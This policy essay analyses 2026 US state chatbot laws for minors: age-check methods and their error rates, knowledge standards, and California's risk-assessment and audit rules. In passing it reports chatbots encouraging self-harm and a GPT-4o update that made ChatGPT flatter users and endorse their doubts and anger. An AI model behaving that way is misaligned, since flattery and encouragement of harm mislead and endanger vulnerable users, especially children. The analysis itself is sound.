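Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but every one except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed in another service. Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

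None of this proves that Google wrote the exemptions. Legislators often copy bills from other states, and companies often propose amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role.

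NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (September 2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the most popular chatbots. That description fits a law that defines chatbots by their design and exempts embedded features. It doesn't fit Adam's Law or New York's new act, so it isn't a reason to dismiss state regulation as a whole.

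The Colorado bill divided people who wanted protection for children. Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, had asked the state's lawmakers for a law, but she and the campaign group Blue Rising opposed the bill at the committee hearing in May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was following the Hawaii bill, told Transformer that such laws would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. His worry is fair, since legislatures seldom return quickly to a subject they have just dealt with, although California did so within a year and New York added its second law less than a year and a half after its first.

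### How many states have a law

At least twelve states had enacted a chatbot law by July 2026. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives a total of twelve as of that month, with Hawaii the latest. MultiState also counts twelve for the first half of the year but names only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Adding Hawaii, whose bill was then still waiting for the governor's signature, brings the list to twelve. MultiState describes all eleven as 2026 laws, but California and New York passed theirs in 2025.

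Adam's Law and S9051B, which New York's governor signed on 28 October, don't raise the total because both states were already on the list. Arizona's governor vetoed the state's bill. Counts also differ because people disagree about which laws to include. For example, a list will be longer if it includes laws on mental health chatbots, which Utah has regulated since 2025.

### When an operator counts as knowing

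Most companion laws apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Under that standard, a user's message that she has an eighth-grade maths test tomorrow is evidence against the operator. If a law instead requires actual knowledge, the operator can argue that its software processed the message but nobody at the company knew her age.

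The state bills that Transformer examined used narrower wording. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's extra duties applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child who chats without an account. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called such wording a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, however, objected that even Hawaii's standard could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about behaviour.

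Under an actual-knowledge rule alone, an operator can reduce its duties by not checking users' ages. Colorado tries to prevent this by separately requiring operators to estimate age using "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. The protections for minors then apply once the operator knows that a user is a minor. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) added draft criteria for deciding when an operator has wilfully disregarded "clear and convincing" information about a minor's age. Those criteria will have to settle cases like that of the girl in eighth grade. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until 26 October.

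New York's act defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. But it also forbids an operator to offer any user the features banned for minors until it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. The act therefore hardly works as an actual-knowledge law, because an operator can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age. The Business Council called the two standards conflicting, and in effect they are, because adults also have to pass an age check before they can use those features.

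### California's choice

Section 21811 of Adam's Law, in the text CalMatters (2026) publishes, gives operators two options, neither of which depends on what the operator already knows. They can determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

An operator that determines ages must first use the age signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems and app stores to provide. If that signal isn't enough to determine a user's age, the operator must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The state's attorney general proposed regulations under that law in May and expects to finish them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong report that the proposal allows facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic techniques, but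 not self-declaration or a minimum age in the terms of service.

The second option would annoy adults because the default settings for children include limits on time and memory, and the operator can't lift them until it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child. An operator that chose this option would probably start everyone in the child's version and check only the adults who asked to leave it. It would do fewer checks, but anyone who wanted the full product would still have to prove their age.

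An operator can also exclude children. It must then determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it is exempt from the risk assessments, audits and design rules. This gives companies a strong reason to follow Character.AI and bar minors. It also makes the quality of the age check even more important, because a 14-year-old who gets past a weak check would be using a chatbot whose maker had no duty under Adam's Law to make it safe for children.

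### How the checks work

The weakest age check is asking users for their date of birth. Under New York's act, until the attorney general's rules are in force, an operator may rely on a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. Children have an obvious reason to claim to be 18, but few adults would lie to get a more restricted chatbot.

A chatbot's maker can learn a user's age range from the operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up a phone or computer. When the user later downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app requests a signal that gives one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The maker doesn't need the exact birth date, and under California law it counts as having actual knowledge of the range it receives.

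The signal is only as accurate as the age entered during setup, which California doesn't require the operating system to check against a document. A parent setting up a child's first phone will often enter the correct age, but a child who resets an old phone alone may not. A family tablet registered to an adult would also give the wrong age for everyone else who uses it. California rejects self-declared ages for chatbots on the web but accepts a signal that may be based on one. If developers have clear and convincing evidence that contradicts the signal, however, they must rely on that evidence instead. A browser may send no signal, so the fallback methods matter most for chatbots used in a browser.

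In a document check, the user photographs a driving licence or passport and usually takes a selfie for comparison. The document gives an exact date of birth. The check fails mainly when the document is forged or borrowed, or when the user's face isn't matched to the photo. Many 16- and 17-year-olds have no such document, but an operator that only wants to separate adults from minors can treat anyone who doesn't produce one as a minor.

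Face estimation doesn't require a document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a user's age from a selfie, and the operator compares the estimate with a cut-off. This doesn't require identifying the user, but the user has to trust the company to delete the picture.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a different method, which predicts age from behaviour. Its model uses the age of the account, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, or can't determine whether they are, ChatGPT switches to its teenage settings. An adult given those settings by mistake can have them removed by taking a selfie for an outside company to check. An advantage of this method is that most users never have to submit anything. But a new account provides little behaviour to analyse, so a child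 could have several intense conversations before the model has much data.

Cryptographic proofs are meant to establish a user's age as reliably as an identity document, without showing the document to the chatbot's operator. An authority that knows a person's birth date, such as a licensing office, signs a digital credential and stores it on the person's phone. When a chatbot requires proof of age, the phone computes a mathematical proof that it holds a validly signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago. The operator can check the proof against the authority's public key without learning the user's name or birth date. A well-designed system also makes each proof look different, so that two companies can't compare proofs to discover that they share a customer. The mathematics is very reliable, but the proof doesn't show who is holding the phone, so a child who knows a parent's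 passcode may be able to use the parent's credential.

### Mistakes around the age of 18

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, tested six programs that estimate age from faces in photographs in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the best program's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

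An average error of three years sounds small until it is applied to people near the cut-off. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. The share of people who would pass as adults is then roughly as follows:

| True age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 12% | under 1% |
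| 15½ | 26% | 1% |
| 17½ | 45% | 3% |
| 21½ | 82% | 18% |
| 30½ | over 99% | 92% |

Moving the cut-off to 25 keeps out nearly all minors, but more than four in five 21-year-olds then have to prove their age another way. Operators that use such a margin therefore need a second method, usually a document.

The table probably understates how accurate face estimation is for teenagers, because the 3.1-year error is an average over many ages. Yoti, a British company that sells the technology, reports an average error of a little over one year for those aged 13 to 17 in its own tests. With an average error of 1.3 years, fewer than 1% of 13½-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 18, but 38% of 17½-year-olds would. No plausible improvement would let face estimation distinguish someone just under 18 from someone just over. But wrongly giving a 17-year-old adult settings is usually less worrying than giving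 them to a 13-year-old.

Fewer figures are available on how accurately systems predict age from behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI may well have improved it since.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and it misses 12% of the minors and wrongly classes 5% of the adults as minors (the 5% is invented for this example). Then 12,000 minors get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the child's version, where they make up about a third of the users. If the operator makes the system stricter, so that it misses only 4% of minors but misclassifies 15% of adults, 4,000 minors get the adult version and 135,000 adults get the child's version, where they outnumber the minors.

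Adults usually far outnumber minors, so even a low rate of mistaking adults for minors affects many people. The mistake matters little to an adult who can take a selfie and leave the child's version in a minute, but one who is wary of giving a chatbot company a face scan may put up with the restrictions or go elsewhere.

### Privacy, access and anonymity

Bagchi told Transformer that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". Taken literally, this is too strong, because an operating system's signal reveals only an age range and a cryptographic proof can reveal less. It is more accurate as a description of what companies often do. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which an outside contractor had held to review disputes about age. Unlike a stolen password,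 which is easy to change, a passport photograph may be useful to criminals for years.

Supporters of the New York bill said age checks needn't work this way. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance". The act includes several rules meant to provide this. Until the attorney general's rules take over, the method must retain no more data than a reasonable minimum, and operators must offer more than one method. They may use the information they collect only to determine age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt.

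The text requires at least one method that either avoids government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. LaCasse reports a stricter rule, that one method must not rely on government identification. Under the text, a company could have a contractor inspect passports and pass on only a yes or no, even if all its other methods also required a passport. People without a passport would then have no way to verify their age. Most companies will probably offer face estimation anyway because it is cheap and quick, but the attorney general could close the gap by requiring an option without documents.

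Some users also want anonymity from more than the chatbot's operator. A woman asking a chatbot how to leave a violent husband may not want any company to have a record that she used it. If a contractor checks her passport, it may learn which service sent her, even if the operator never learns her name. A cryptographic proof can prevent both disclosures, as long as the credential's issuer isn't told where she uses it. These concerns about adults' access will also feature in constitutional challenges to the checks.

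The deletion rule exempts information that other state or federal laws require a company to keep. If a child gets through a check and is later harmed, the operator and the family will both want evidence about whether the check was sound, but the selfie should already have been deleted. An operator could keep the result, date and method without the picture, which would at least show that a check took place.

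Another approach is to protect all users, which removes the need for age checks. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, offers protections to all chatbot users. This approach works well for rules that adults would also want, such as a ban on encouraging suicide, but less well for limits on romantic conversation or time spent chatting, which many adults would resent.

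A more practical worry for companies is having to build a separate age check for every state. The Future of Privacy Forum asked Colorado to keep its rules on age estimation flexible and interoperable. Eichen and Leong think largely the same techniques will satisfy Colorado's draft rules and California's. New York goes further by requiring a choice of methods, so a company that wants one system for all three states will probably have to build it around New York's rules.

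## Proving a chatbot safe before children can use it

An age check shows an operator which users are children, but not whether its chatbot is safe for them. Companies can release most products without permission and face a lawsuit only if someone gets hurt. Under a proof-of-safety duty, a company must show that its product is safe enough before children can use it. Lawmakers have also considered several weaker duties, which differ mainly in who judges the product and when.

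### From publishing a policy to winning approval

The table starts with the duty that asks least of an operator.

| Duty | What the operator must do | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Describe its protections for children | The operator |
| Assess risks | Study possible harms and record what it did about them | The operator |
| Have an audit | Let an outsider check its controls | An auditor the operator pays |
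| Meet a safety standard | Keep the chatbot from doing listed things | Usually a court, after release |
| Win approval | Submit evidence from tests and trials | A public agency, before release |

Even a published policy has some value, because a state can sue a company for deceiving parents if its practice doesn't match its promises. A risk assessment makes staff look for problems and leaves a record that a court can read later, but the company decides what to assess and judges the results itself. An audit brings in an outsider, who may check only whether the company followed its procedures, and a chatbot can still give a suicidal child bad advice even if those procedures are excellent.

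Safety standards and approval both concern how the product behaves. Under a standard, the maker can release the product once it decides the product is good enough, then defend that decision if something goes wrong, whereas approval requires it to persuade someone else before release.

### The standard that Newsom vetoed

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, a strict safety standard that did not become law. The bill would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, that conduct included encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating or illegal activity, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions with the child.

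Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He called such interactions abhorrent but wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots. He argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely, and that the state can't prepare them by keeping it from them. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

His worry about the wording was reasonable. Almost any chatbot can give a terrible reply if enough people talk to it for long enough. The best of the leading models in the SAFE-Teen tests still failed 10% of the criteria after being told that the user was a teenager. A court might have read "foreseeably" to cover only conduct that careful testing would have revealed. But companies would have had to launch without knowing how courts would read the word, and many would probably have barred minors.

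This argument applies only to the word "capable". A law could instead set a maximum failure rate on specified tests, which a company could meet.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a twin of Adam's Law by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that child-safety and civil society groups criticised both the measure and how its backers had drafted it, and that the two organisations put it on hold. Adam's Law grew out of the same framework of age checks, risk assessments and audits.

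### Bans as recalls

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues for full approval before release. Drug makers must complete laboratory, animal and human tests before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them sell a drug. Software companies mostly face no such requirement, on the assumption that their products don't affect health. Bernstein thinks that research on social media has discredited this assumption and that companions make it even harder to defend.

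Under her proposal, a company launching a companion would have to show that the product stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. But many companions are already on the market, so she considers recalls more urgent. She argues that the proposed bans on companions for minors are in effect recalls, because they withdraw an unsafe product from children until its maker redesigns it. She doesn't count laws that let children use companions with a parent's consent as recalls, since some minors would keep access.

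The comparison is meant to make bans seem less final. Bernstein points out that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Recalling a chatbot could also be simpler than recalling a toaster, because the company can change or disable a feature remotely, as carmakers now do to fix some faults. She also argues for a rule that binds all companies, because one acting alone loses users to more addictive rivals.

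The argument about competition is strong, but the comparison with recalls is incomplete. In a recall, someone identifies a defect, and the product can return once the maker fixes it. A ban on chatbots that simulate companionship treats companionship itself as the defect. A maker can return to the market by selling a homework tool, but not by proving its companion safe, because no agency has the power to examine the proof. Bernstein accepts that nobody yet has recall authority over companions and suggests giving it to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body. A ban would work like a recall only if a law named that body and specified what evidence it would accept.

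Bernstein also says that companions "demonstrably harm public health", a stronger claim than the mixed studies of adolescents support. But her proposal doesn't depend on it. When nobody knows whether a product harms children, current rules leave them exposed to harm that may occur before anyone can prove it. If products needed approval first, companies would lose sales and some children would go without a product that might have helped them. Bernstein prefers the second risk, and people who think the evidence of harm is weak can still agree with her.

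Other officials and campaigners have asked for tests before release but not for approval. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful flattery and delusional replies before a model reached the public, and a recall if the company couldn't stop such replies. They also wanted outside researchers to be free to test systems before release and publish the results without the company's permission. The letter didn't propose that anyone decide whether a model had passed.

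Mothers Against Media Addiction, a campaign group, compares chatbots with cribs and car seats. An American manufacturer must have an accredited laboratory test its cribs against a federal standard before selling them, but no agency approves each model. A similar rule could be a useful compromise for chatbots. It would need a published standard and independent laboratories, but it would avoid the years that drug approval can take.

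### How the FDA treats mental-health chatbots

The FDA already regulates some chatbots, because software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs to deal with the FDA, while a company that sells the same model as a caring friend usually doesn't. Bernstein wants regulators to look at a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intent.

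The current rule can favour less careful companies. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied mainly on scripted replies, closed in mid-2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General-purpose chatbots kept answering questions about depression without going through the FDA's process. In November 2025 the agency's advisers met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI, but the discussion covered products with a medical purpose, not ordinary companion chatbots.

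Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless they designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. This uses the FDA's existing role to stop companions from posing as therapists, but it doesn't involve the agency in decisions about companions themselves.

The FDA also weighs a medicine's benefits against its harms. Doctors accept serious side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a cough sweet. Under a similar test, a companion's maker would have to say how its product benefits a 14-year-old, and a regulator is unlikely to count keeping users talking as a benefit. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have a stronger case, because its product can also explain subjects such as chemistry.

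### What Adam's Law requires before release

Under the California law's text, as published by CalMatters, an operator that lets children use its chatbots must carry out and document a risk assessment before offering Californians a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. The rule applies from 1 July 2027. The office of Senator Padilla, the law's author, lists risk assessments before release among "some of the toughest child safety protections in the country".

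The assessment concerns four covered harms, meaning harms that the law tells operators to look for:

- physical or financial harm that the operator could reasonably foresee
- psychological or emotional harm that is severe, reasonably foreseeable and judged by its effect on "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- discrimination that breaks state or federal law.

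Suicide and self-injury count as physical harm, so they don't have to pass the severity and reasonable-child tests that apply to loneliness and emotional reliance. Those tests are awkward because the studies suggest that chatbots may do most harm to a vulnerable minority. An operator could argue that a reply that distressed a depressed 13-year-old wouldn't have seriously affected an ordinary one. A court might answer that a reasonable child can be depressed, but the text leaves this unclear.

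The document must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the operator's methods in general terms. The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own and any child-safety experts who helped it develop new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment it made for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

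The rule about benchmarks is sensible, because a developer can fit its product to a public test. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of conversations, require long ones, or set a failing score. An operator could run a small test, report poor results, take some measures in response and release the chatbot. Those measures must "reasonably mitigate" the risks the assessment identified, so a company that did almost nothing would break the law. Still, nobody else has to agree that the measures are enough before children start using the product.

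The mitigation duty also covers only the risks identified in the assessment, so a company that searches more thoroughly for risks gives itself more work. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, raised this problem in April and asked for a duty to reduce all child-safety risks.

A chatbot already available on 1 July 2027 also seems to need no assessment until it changes substantially. An earlier draft required operators to finish their first assessments by that date, but the final text requires one only before a new or modified chatbot is released. Because operators update popular products often, ChatGPT may need an assessment soon, while a rarely updated companion app may go without one for longer.

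A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. A new underlying model would almost certainly count. A small change to the hidden instructions may be harder to classify, even though it can turn a polite assistant into a flirtatious one. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025 would test the definition. It added no obvious new function, but a lawyer could easily argue that endorsing users' doubts and anger is a material change in performance.

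### Audits from 2029

The law also requires a child safety audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether the operator's controls comply. Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. Under California's usual timetable, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which meets the deadline.

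Existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029, and chatbots released after that date need one before release. Further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an extra audit before a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children, which again gives the operator an incentive not to find an increase.

Auditors must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies for complying with the law. They must also describe the protections it adopted, any tests of whether they work, and material departures from the rules. But they don't have to talk to the chatbot themselves. The operator must have an audit but doesn't have to pass it. A bad report would help a prosecutor but wouldn't automatically keep the chatbot off the market.

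AB 1405 bars the auditors from having interests that would impair their independence, auditing their own work, or assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, as accountants do. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

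The two laws leave a gap in the rules on auditor independence. The audit section of Adam's Law that will apply omits detailed independence rules because AB 1405 supplies them, but AB 1405 applies them only to registered auditors. Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. An operator could therefore hire an unregistered firm in 2028 that is bound by little more than the requirement in Adam's Law to be independent. The state could reduce the problem by opening the register early.

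According to the official summary of Adam's Law, the lead auditor must also certify the results under penalty of perjury, but that requirement appears only in the version of the section that will not take effect. AB 1405 requires a weaker promise from registered auditors, a signed statement that they followed its rules.

Until 2032, the audit section exempts any operator with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An analysis from the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. Nearly all of them probably fall below the threshold, while OpenAI, Google and Meta are above it. Companions did far worse than general-purpose chatbots in the tests by Brewster and colleagues, so the audits will at first skip most of the products with the worst record. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to protect the most children,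 because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than any companion app. A threshold based on the number of child users would have addressed both concerns better than one based on revenue.

Parents will see only a small part of this work. An operator must publish a child safety policy and, within 90 days of receiving an audit report, a high-level summary of it. The California attorney general also receives a summary and can obtain the report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, but the report then stays confidential. Operators don't have to publish the risk assessment or send it to the state, so if a smaller company is exempt from audits, people outside it might never see the assessment unless there is an investigation or a lawsuit.

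### What lawmakers removed

Legislators removed several stronger provisions before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June, and the marked-up text on CalMatters shows later cuts. The table combines provisions from several drafts.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Ensure no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor | None |
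| Timing of risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Contents | Likelihood of harm, differences by age, known vulnerabilities, data from actual use | Summary of evaluations and methods |
| Risks to reduce | Any child-safety risk | Risks identified in the assessment |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Attorney general | Receives full reports and publishes yearly findings | Receives summaries and may ask for a report |
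| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | None |

The general duty was the most important loss. It would have made the operator responsible for the chatbot's safety as well as the paperwork, so a company with a perfect assessment could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable. It wouldn't have required companies to prove a chatbot safe before release, but the prospect of defending the product in court would have given them a reason to gather that proof.

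Removing the list of contents may matter almost as much, because operators can now leave out data from actual use and separate results by age. Data from actual use could reveal failures that simulated children miss, and separate results by age would show whether a chatbot that suits a 17-year-old is unsafe for a 12-year-old.

Adam's Law therefore requires companies to look for danger, respond reasonably and, if they are large, let an auditor check the response later. That is considerably more than publishing a policy, and the resulting documents could be valuable evidence in lawsuits. But the law doesn't require companies to prove that a chatbot is safe before releasing it. The closest requirement is the audit that a large operator will need before launching a new chatbot after 2029, and even that audit has no pass mark.

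### How many test conversations would be enough

Some kinds of proof are feasible. Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot rarely encourages suicide when a child hints at it. The company runs *n* independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

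To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If it finds one failure, it needs about 47,000 conversations in total. Mock and colleagues ran about 900 conversations for each combination of chatbot configuration and prompt, so even a perfect score would only show a failure rate below about 1 in 300. KORA's test of 11 apps had about 104 conversations per app, so a perfect score would only rule out failure rates above nearly 3%.

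A rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. If a million children each had one such conversation in a year, that rate would allow 100 dangerous replies. But computers can run the tests quickly. At a hypothetical price of a dollar each, 30,000 test conversations would cost $30,000, which is trivial for OpenAI and manageable for many start-ups.

Checking the replies is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 1,000, reviewers could easily read the roughly 30 false alarms in every 30,000 conversations. Failures the judge misses are more worrying, because nobody knows which conversations to reread.

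The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. A company could reach 30,000 conversations by running 100 scenarios 300 times each. This would reduce the uncertainty about those scenarios, but the company would learn little about how the chatbot responds to a child whose problem isn't among them. It would also learn little about 300-message conversations by testing 20-message chats. More varied tests help find situations that nobody thought of.

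### How many children a trial would need

Testing a chatbot's replies can't show how the chatbot affects children. To measure that, a company would need a trial comparing children who used the chatbot with similar children who didn't. The numbers below are based on two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Change over a year | Children needed in each group |
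|---|---|
| Suicide deaths rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 | about 235,000 |
| Suicide deaths rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000 | about 16.5 million |
| Suicidal thoughts rise from 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |
| Suicidal thoughts rise from 20% to 27.5% | about 500 |

Even a doubling of deaths would be very hard to detect. With 235,000 children in each group, researchers would expect about 24 deaths in one and 47 in the other. Detecting a 10% rise would take 33 million children, more than the number of Americans aged 13 to 17. No company can prove by experiment that its chatbot causes no extra deaths, so a law requiring that proof would in practice ban children from using chatbots.

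Suicidal thoughts are far more common, so a trial could measure them with about 13,000 children in total, which would be expensive but possible for the biggest companies. If 63% dropped out, as in the study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers would have to recruit about 17,600 children for each group. A two-group trial the size of the four-week ChatGPT trial, which had 981 participants, could reliably detect only a very large rise, to about 27.5%.

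An average can also hide harm to a small group, such as lonely 13-year-olds, so the researchers would need to include enough of them to study that group separately.

### Measuring a substitute

When an outcome is too rare or too slow to count, researchers often measure something else that should predict it. Studies of chatbots could, instead of counting suicides, measure suicidal thoughts, loneliness, time spent with friends, or whether a child told an adult about a problem. A regulator could also use the chatbot's replies, which are the easiest to measure but the least direct evidence of what happens to the child.

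A chatbot could do better on a substitute measure without making children safer. It might show a crisis number every time a child mentions suicide but lead children to stop mentioning it, or reduce loneliness for a month while replacing a friendship. The same problem has occurred in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but patients taking them died more often.

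Using several substitute measures helps, especially if they cover different steps between a chatbot's reply and a death. A better reply should make a child more likely to tell an adult, which should lead to help. If replies improved but no more children told an adult, researchers would know that part of this explanation was wrong. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in tests needs fixing whatever its users report, so waiting for perfect measures would be a mistake.

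### Trials with minors

A trial designed to count deaths would be unethical even if affordable, because researchers would have to stop and protect the children if they began to see the difference they were looking for. Trials of milder outcomes can be acceptable with a parent's permission, the child's agreement, and a clinician who can step in. If a study would expose children to more than a slight increase over minimal risk, American federal rules generally allow it only if it might directly benefit them.

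Safety precautions also limit what a trial can show. Researchers would probably exclude children who were already suicidal, the group lawmakers worry about most. Regular calls from a clinician would protect the participants but make the trial unlike ordinary use.

Not testing chatbots also carries risk, because children already use them. Bernstein argues that without tests before release, every user becomes a test subject. Federal rules for research on people mostly cover publicly funded research and studies for the FDA, so a company that changes its chatbot for half its teenage users may face fewer ethical checks than a university that wants to ask those teenagers about the change.

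One better design would test safeguards among teenagers who already use a chatbot. Half could get the usual version and half a version with a stricter limit or a more persistent referral to an adult. The comparison would show whether the safeguard worked without giving anyone a riskier product than before. Researchers could also randomly choose which users got a new safeguard first. Neither design would show whether having a chatbot is better than having none, but operators can start running both now.

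### When the product keeps changing

Unlike a medicine, a chatbot can change after approval, and its model may be replaced before a one-year trial has finished. Bernstein therefore argues for monitoring products for as long as they are in use. She attributes the problem partly to AI systems that modify themselves by learning from data. More often, operators change the model, its instructions or its safeguards. These changes are easier to regulate because a company can test them before release.

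Updates can make a chatbot worse, as KORA's scores for OpenAI's models showed, so approving one version doesn't show that the next is safe. But a full trial for every update would delay improvements, including fixes for dangerous behaviour, as well as mistakes.

The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a maker submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. A rule for chatbots could work similarly. The company would repeat a fixed set of automated tests for every update, while a new kind of memory or voice would also require a study with real users. After release, it would watch for rising complaints or crisis messages and withdraw an update that went wrong, as OpenAI did with one for GPT-4o.

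### Who decides what is safe enough

A calculation can show that a failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but not whether that rate is acceptable. That should depend on how serious the harm is. A chatbot that flatters one child in 100 is annoying, but one that encourages suicide at that rate should not be on sale. It should also depend on what the children would do otherwise. If strict rules removed a fairly safe chatbot and its users moved to an unsafe foreign app, the rules could leave them worse off.

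Under Adam's Law, the operator first decides which measures are "reasonable", and a court may review that choice after a child has been hurt. Courts hear both sides and examine evidence in detail, but they decide slowly and can't set a numerical limit for the whole industry. An agency could set one in advance and revise it, though it would need staff who understand the products and could resist pressure from the companies. A legislature has the best claim to speak for the public but is badly placed to choose test scenarios. The sensible division is for lawmakers to say which harms matter most and for an agency to turn those priorities into tests and limits. California's final law identifies the priority harms but leaves most of the tests and limits to operators.

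### Too vague, too costly or too weak

The industry's main objection was that companies couldn't tell what the bill required. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the standard of severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. The criticism has some force, because an engineer planning a test needs something more specific than the ideas of reasonable adults and severe distress that courts have long worked with. The best remedy would be published examples and thresholds. Earlier drafts required the attorney general to write rules for the audits, but the coalition wanted the legislature to define them. Lawmakers put the audit rules into the law, but without the thresholds that would have made them clearer.

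The coalition also called yearly assessments unworkable and said that audits in Europe had become continuous and expensive. It feared that publishing internal assessments would make staff less frank. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the costs would fall hardest on small firms. Lawmakers addressed many of these objections by dropping the yearly timetable, letting similar chatbots share an assessment, keeping reports confidential and exempting smaller companies from audits. The argument about frankness is the most persuasive, because an engineer may hesitate to write "this could kill someone" in a document that journalists will read. It justifies some secrecy for working notes but not for test results, which parents need to compare products.

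Cost is a weaker reason to exempt a small company from testing altogether. Even small restaurants have to meet hygiene rules. The state could lower the cost for small firms by providing shared tests or paying for audits, which would protect their users without favouring OpenAI.

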